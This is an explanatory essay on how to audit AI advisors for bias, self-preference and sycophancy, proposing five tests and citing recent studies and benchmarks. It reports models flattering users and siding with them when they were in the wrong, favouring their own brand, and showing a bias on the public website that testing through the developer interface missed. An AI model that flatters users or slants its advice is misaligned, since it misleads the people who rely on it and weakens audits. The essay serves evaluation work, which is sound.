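For choices of school, job and treatment, the safest advisor takes no money from anyone with a stake in the answer. If the advisor runs on a platform that sells ads, the developer should keep it separate from the ad system and publish the advisor's instructions. An auditor can then test the separation by changing which school or clinic pays and checking that the recommendations stay the same. The tests can include cases where one option is worse than another in some way and better in none.

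## Testing an advisor for unpaid bias and undue influence

An advisor that takes no money from schools, employers or clinics can still favour some of them. Its training data may contain more praise for one career than for others, and a developer that trains it on users' ratings may teach it to agree with whatever users say first. Changing who pays won't reveal either problem. An auditor can look for both with five tests, starting with the cheapest.

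| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for recommendations without stating any preferences | What the advisor recommends by default | Whether the default is wrong, and whether it survives once people state their wishes |
| 2. Change only the person's identity, then only their wishes | Different advice for people who want the same thing, or the same advice for people who want different things | A bias that affects everyone equally |
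| 3. Plant dominated options | Advice that no taste could justify | Steering between options that each suit somebody |
| 4. Randomise real users between advisors, or between advice now and advice later | Whether the advisor changes what people choose | Why it does so, and small effects |
| 5. Ask the same people again months later | Regret, and choices that didn't last | People who don't reply, and people who have come to accept a bad choice |

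### The default leaning

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 20 open questions about careers, study, investment and start-ups. The researchers asked each question in five wordings and had the models list five recommendations, best first. Something related to AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about what to study and in 61% of the lists about careers.

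These figures show a leaning towards AI but not necessarily a bias, because nobody knows how often a good advisor would recommend it. The wording of the questions may also have inflated the figures. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising current options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. An auditor should also include plainer questions, such as "What could I study?"

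To look for bias, the researchers compared the models' salary estimates with US government wage records for AI jobs and for closely matched non-AI jobs. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. When the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

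An error of that size could matter to Nadia, the accountant with three job offers. Suppose the start-up hadn't yet named a salary, and her advisor estimated it 10% too high, at £41,800 instead of £38,000. The start-up's utility would rise from 52 to 61.5, moving it from last place to within half a point of the bank. Her stated weights and the arithmetic would both be correct, so she would have little reason to suspect the result.

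Trabelsi and colleagues gave the models no web access and switched off most of their reasoning, so an advisor that looks up salaries may do better. The auditor should test the advisor in the form people use.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 900 descriptions of American school students, each written in 15 versions. One version referred to "a student", and the others added a label for race and gender, social class or immigrant background. Each model answered three multiple-choice questions about every version, for a total of 243,000 answers. Since only the label changed, any consistent difference in the answers must come from it.

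The clearest differences were by social class. When a description contained little besides the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student" on a scale from 1 to 4, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher.

More precise descriptions reduced the bias. The average difference, ignoring direction, fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. Asking Mira for her grades therefore leaves the advisor less to guess from her background. But this didn't help with every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points above unlabelled ones when the description gave average grades.

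Some labels raised the ratings where one might expect the opposite. With minimal descriptions, African American girls got higher ratings for college than "a student" did. When a description was vague and negative, nearly every label improved the ratings. An auditor who averages over all groups and descriptions may see little bias, because the increases cancel the reductions. Adamczyk and colleagues found GPT-5.2 the least biased of the six models and Grok 4.1 Fast the most divided by class, but these comparisons average over several kinds of decision, so increases and reductions may partly cancel there too. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, unlike in a conversation with a counsellor.

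An advisor can sometimes fairly give different answers to different students. A student from a poor family may need a cheaper college, so an advisor could reasonably recommend one, but poverty is no reason to rate the student's potential lower. To separate the effect of budget from bias, the auditor can state the same family budget in every version and change only the label.

Next, the auditor keeps the identity fixed and changes one wish at a time to check that the recommendation changes when it should. An advisor that recommended Middle to everyone would pass the identity test but fail this one. Basu's study showed that acknowledging the wish isn't enough.

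A model's ratings can also depend on which model it is told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had GPT-4o rate the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When its instructions identified it as ChatGPT, it gave an average rating of 4.77 to a chatbot powered by GPT and 4.61 to one powered by Gemini. When they identified it as Gemini, the averages were 4.57 for the GPT chatbot and 5.12 for the Gemini one. The researchers ran similar tests with security software and with job candidates who had praised one model or the other.

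Most of these differences were less than a quarter of a point, but they were consistent. If one drew a rating for each option at random, the option linked to the model's assigned identity would have the higher rating 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased lowered that only to 64.9%. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to work for OpenAI or Google might therefore get a slanted answer that nobody paid for. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so the auditor would have to repeat the test on a current model.

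Lehr and colleagues also found that the bias could disappear in testing. In a word-matching task, GPT-4o favoured its own name at least 90% of the time on ChatGPT's public website, but only 51–53% of the time through the interface that developers and researchers use. The difference probably arose because the website's hidden instructions identify the model, since adding one line with that information restored the preference. An audit through the developer interface could have missed a bias that was present in everyday use.

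### Planting dominated options

Dominated options like the one in the fund experiment can expose unpaid errors as well as paid influence. Even if the advisor recommends the dominated option in none of 100 independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as 3%. With 300 cases, the limit falls to 1%. If the advisor does make errors, the auditor can ask it directly which option is better. If it answers correctly, the problem is in how it advises rather than in what it knows.

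An option that is clearly worse than another can also distort advice, even if nobody chooses it. Suppose clinic A is close but expensive, and clinic B is cheap but far away. The auditor adds clinic C, which is next door to A and costs even more. C is worse than A but not clearly worse than B, so it may make A look like a bargain. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. If the advisor recommends A more often when C is on the list, something other than Omar's wishes is affecting its advice.

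People fall for decoys too, and an advisor might make this more or less likely. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment that tested 3,793 British and American adults for the decoy effect and three other well-known biases. Some had no AI advice, some could click for it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce people's biases, but the result depended on the AI's design and on which bias was tested.

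### Trials with real users

Tests on software alone can't show whether anyone acts on the advice. For that, the auditor has to assign real people at random. Suppose 20% of applicants choose Middle without the advisor, and the auditor wants to know if the advisor raises this to 25%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

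where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of trials in which the advisor has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The result is

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

A trial needs far more people to detect a smaller effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 in each group. Low use of the advisor also increases the number needed. If only half of those who are offered it use it, a five-point effect on users becomes a rise of 2.5 points in the whole group, and the trial needs about 4,200 people per group. The auditor needs a separate full-sized trial for each of four groups with different values to check them separately.

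Randomising people between two advisors is easy to justify because everyone gets help, but it can't reveal a bias that both advisors share. If both recommend AI degrees to nearly everyone, the trial will show no difference. To avoid this problem, the auditor can give half the applicants the advisor at once and the rest access two weeks later, still well before the deadline. The auditor compares the two groups' draft lists just before the second group gets access. This design can't measure long-term effects, because the comparison ends once both groups have the advisor. A third group could use the neutral fact sheet and questions from the working standard, which would help show whether the advisor informed people or steered them.

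The auditor should record what people choose, because their opinion of an advisor may be a poor guide to its influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people liked AI advice better than human advice, but neither kind changed their behaviour when they had an incentive.

### Asking again months later

Mira can't judge North in the week she applies. The auditor could ask her again in the winter, after a term at her new school, but many people won't answer a follow-up. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 participants (37%) completed a second survey about a year after the first.

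Suppose 37% of applicants reply, and a tenth of those who reply regret their choice. The true share of applicants with regrets could then be anywhere from about 4%, if nobody else has them, to about 67%, if everyone else does. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are unhappy with a school may well be more or less willing than others to answer questions about it. At that reply rate, the auditor would have to start with nearly 3,000 applicants per group to get 1,090 replies. School records can fill part of the gap, since they show who enrolled and who left, even among applicants who don't reply.

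At the follow-up, the auditor can score each person's outcome using the weights they gave before receiving any advice. If Mira said she cared about music and a short journey, the auditor checks whether she plays in an orchestra and how long the bus takes. If her values have changed since then, the old weights will give the wrong score, so it is worth recording her new weights too. The auditor shouldn't rely on asking people whether they are happy with their choice, since they may stand by it as the patients did with the ticked boxes.

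### When the advisor agrees with everyone

A user's first opinion can also sway the advisor, which then reinforces it. Suppose Mira says she will probably go to Middle with her friends, before she has read anything about North. A sycophantic advisor praises the idea and gives her five reasons for it, and she settles on what had been a passing thought. The advisor doesn't favour either school, but it has kept her from hearing something that might have changed her mind.

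Anthropic measured sycophancy in its April 2026 study of personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do, to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under challenge and gave only deserved praise. The classifier flagged 9% of the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they didn't.

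Anthropic then trained newer models on made-up relationship problems in which users push back. To test them, it had each model continue real conversations in which an earlier version had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic used one of its own models to grade the responses, and people checked only a small part of the grading.

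In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models on average sided with the poster in 51% of cases. To test how sycophancy affects people, the researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

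Participants whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They did not seem to notice the flattery. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that participants judged the two kinds of chatbot equally objective.

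The comparison chatbot criticized what people had done, so some of the gap may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Similarly, if Mira tells a school advisor she is leaning toward Middle and it only describes Middle, she may take that as agreement.

An auditor could easily overlook sycophancy, because a default-leaning test gives the advisor no opinion to agree with and a trial that compares only totals may not detect it. Suppose half of all applicants start out leaning toward North and half toward Middle. If 20% of each half change their minds with a neutral fact sheet but only 5% do with a sycophantic advisor, the final split is 50–50 in both cases. The auditor therefore has to record which way people lean before the advice and count how many switch. Just over 70 people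 per group would be enough to detect a difference this large.

The software tests can also include first thoughts. The auditor gives the advisor Mira's full set of values twice, adding "I'm leaning toward North" to one version and "I'm leaning toward Middle" to the other. Some change in the advice is reasonable, because a leaning may reflect something her stated values leave out. But the advice shouldn't change if the leaning favours a dominated option or rests on a false belief, such as the belief that North has no orchestra. The auditor can also reply to a recommendation with "Are you sure? I still think Middle." The advisor should reconsider only if the reply adds a new reason, such as that Mira can't bear to leave her friends.

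### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a broader set of problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Someone could lose a job they loved in any of these ways. In Anthropic's example of a person deciding whether to quit, Claude might give them wrong ideas about their suitability for other work, or lead them to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about. They might also send, unchanged, a cover letter written by Claude that leaves out their real motives.

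Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm. A conversation has the potential to distort values when the user lets the AI make moral judgements or decide what matters to them, and to distort actions when the user lets it make decisions that depend on their values or has it write personal messages for them. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted values in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, at one in 50 to 70 conversations for each form.

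Moderate or severe potential for some form of harm appeared in 5–6% of conversations about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about education and careers. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In about one conversation in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values because of the AI, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. The true rate is likely to be higher, because most people who regret a decision probably don't tell the chatbot.

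These rates are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The measure also counts some sensible behaviour. A frightened patient who asks an advisor to choose may be giving up judgement they ought to keep, or may want help from something better informed. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself.

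Their ratings data are the most useful part for anyone judging an advisor. Users can give Claude's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three forms of harm. The share fell below average when people had apparently acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, since many of them said they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know anything was wrong.

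Feeling good after talking to an AI is also weak evidence that it helps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI that either sought a relationship with them or avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel slightly more positive at the time, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this effect shrank over repeated sessions, and the AI did not benefit their psychological or social health.

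Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants arrive with a favourite school that doesn't suit them. A candid advisor persuades 20 of them to reconsider, but 10 of those are annoyed and give it a thumbs down. A flattering advisor leaves all 30 with the wrong school and annoys nobody. Right after the conversation, 90% approve of the candid advisor and 100% approve of the flattering one, so a developer who chose between them by ratings would pick the one that did more harm. Developers can still use ratings to find out whether an advisor is rude, slow or confusing, but not whether its advice was right.

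Developers often train models with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one by having it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as those it chose from. That is better than the raw ratings might suggest, but training on the preference model's scores wouldn't remove the problem.

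### Benchmarks of support for human agency

A benchmark can check some of these habits without real users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 simulated requests to test whether models ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating people's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and keep social boundaries. Another model scores each answer, starting from 10 and deducting points for specific faults, such as four points for a clarifying question that misses the most important unknown.

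The 25 models tested gave low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation. In that test, a user states a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user toward the conventional option. If Nadia wanted to work for a firm because its name was a palindrome, her advisor could fairly ask whether she was serious, but should then take her answer into account.

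In the test of important decisions, the user asks the model to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer, and gives reasons why the model should decide, such as stress. An advisor can recommend an option and still do well, as long as it leaves the choice to the person. But a developer who maximised the score might produce an advisor that never recommends anything. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise. The benchmark also scores only single replies to simulated users, so it can't show whether the advice helped anyone choose better.

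Developers now replace their models every few months, and each new model may have different biases. An auditor can rerun the benchmark and the software tests for every release. But a trial with 1,090 applicants per group takes a whole admissions season, and people may be using a different model by the time the follow-up answers arrive.
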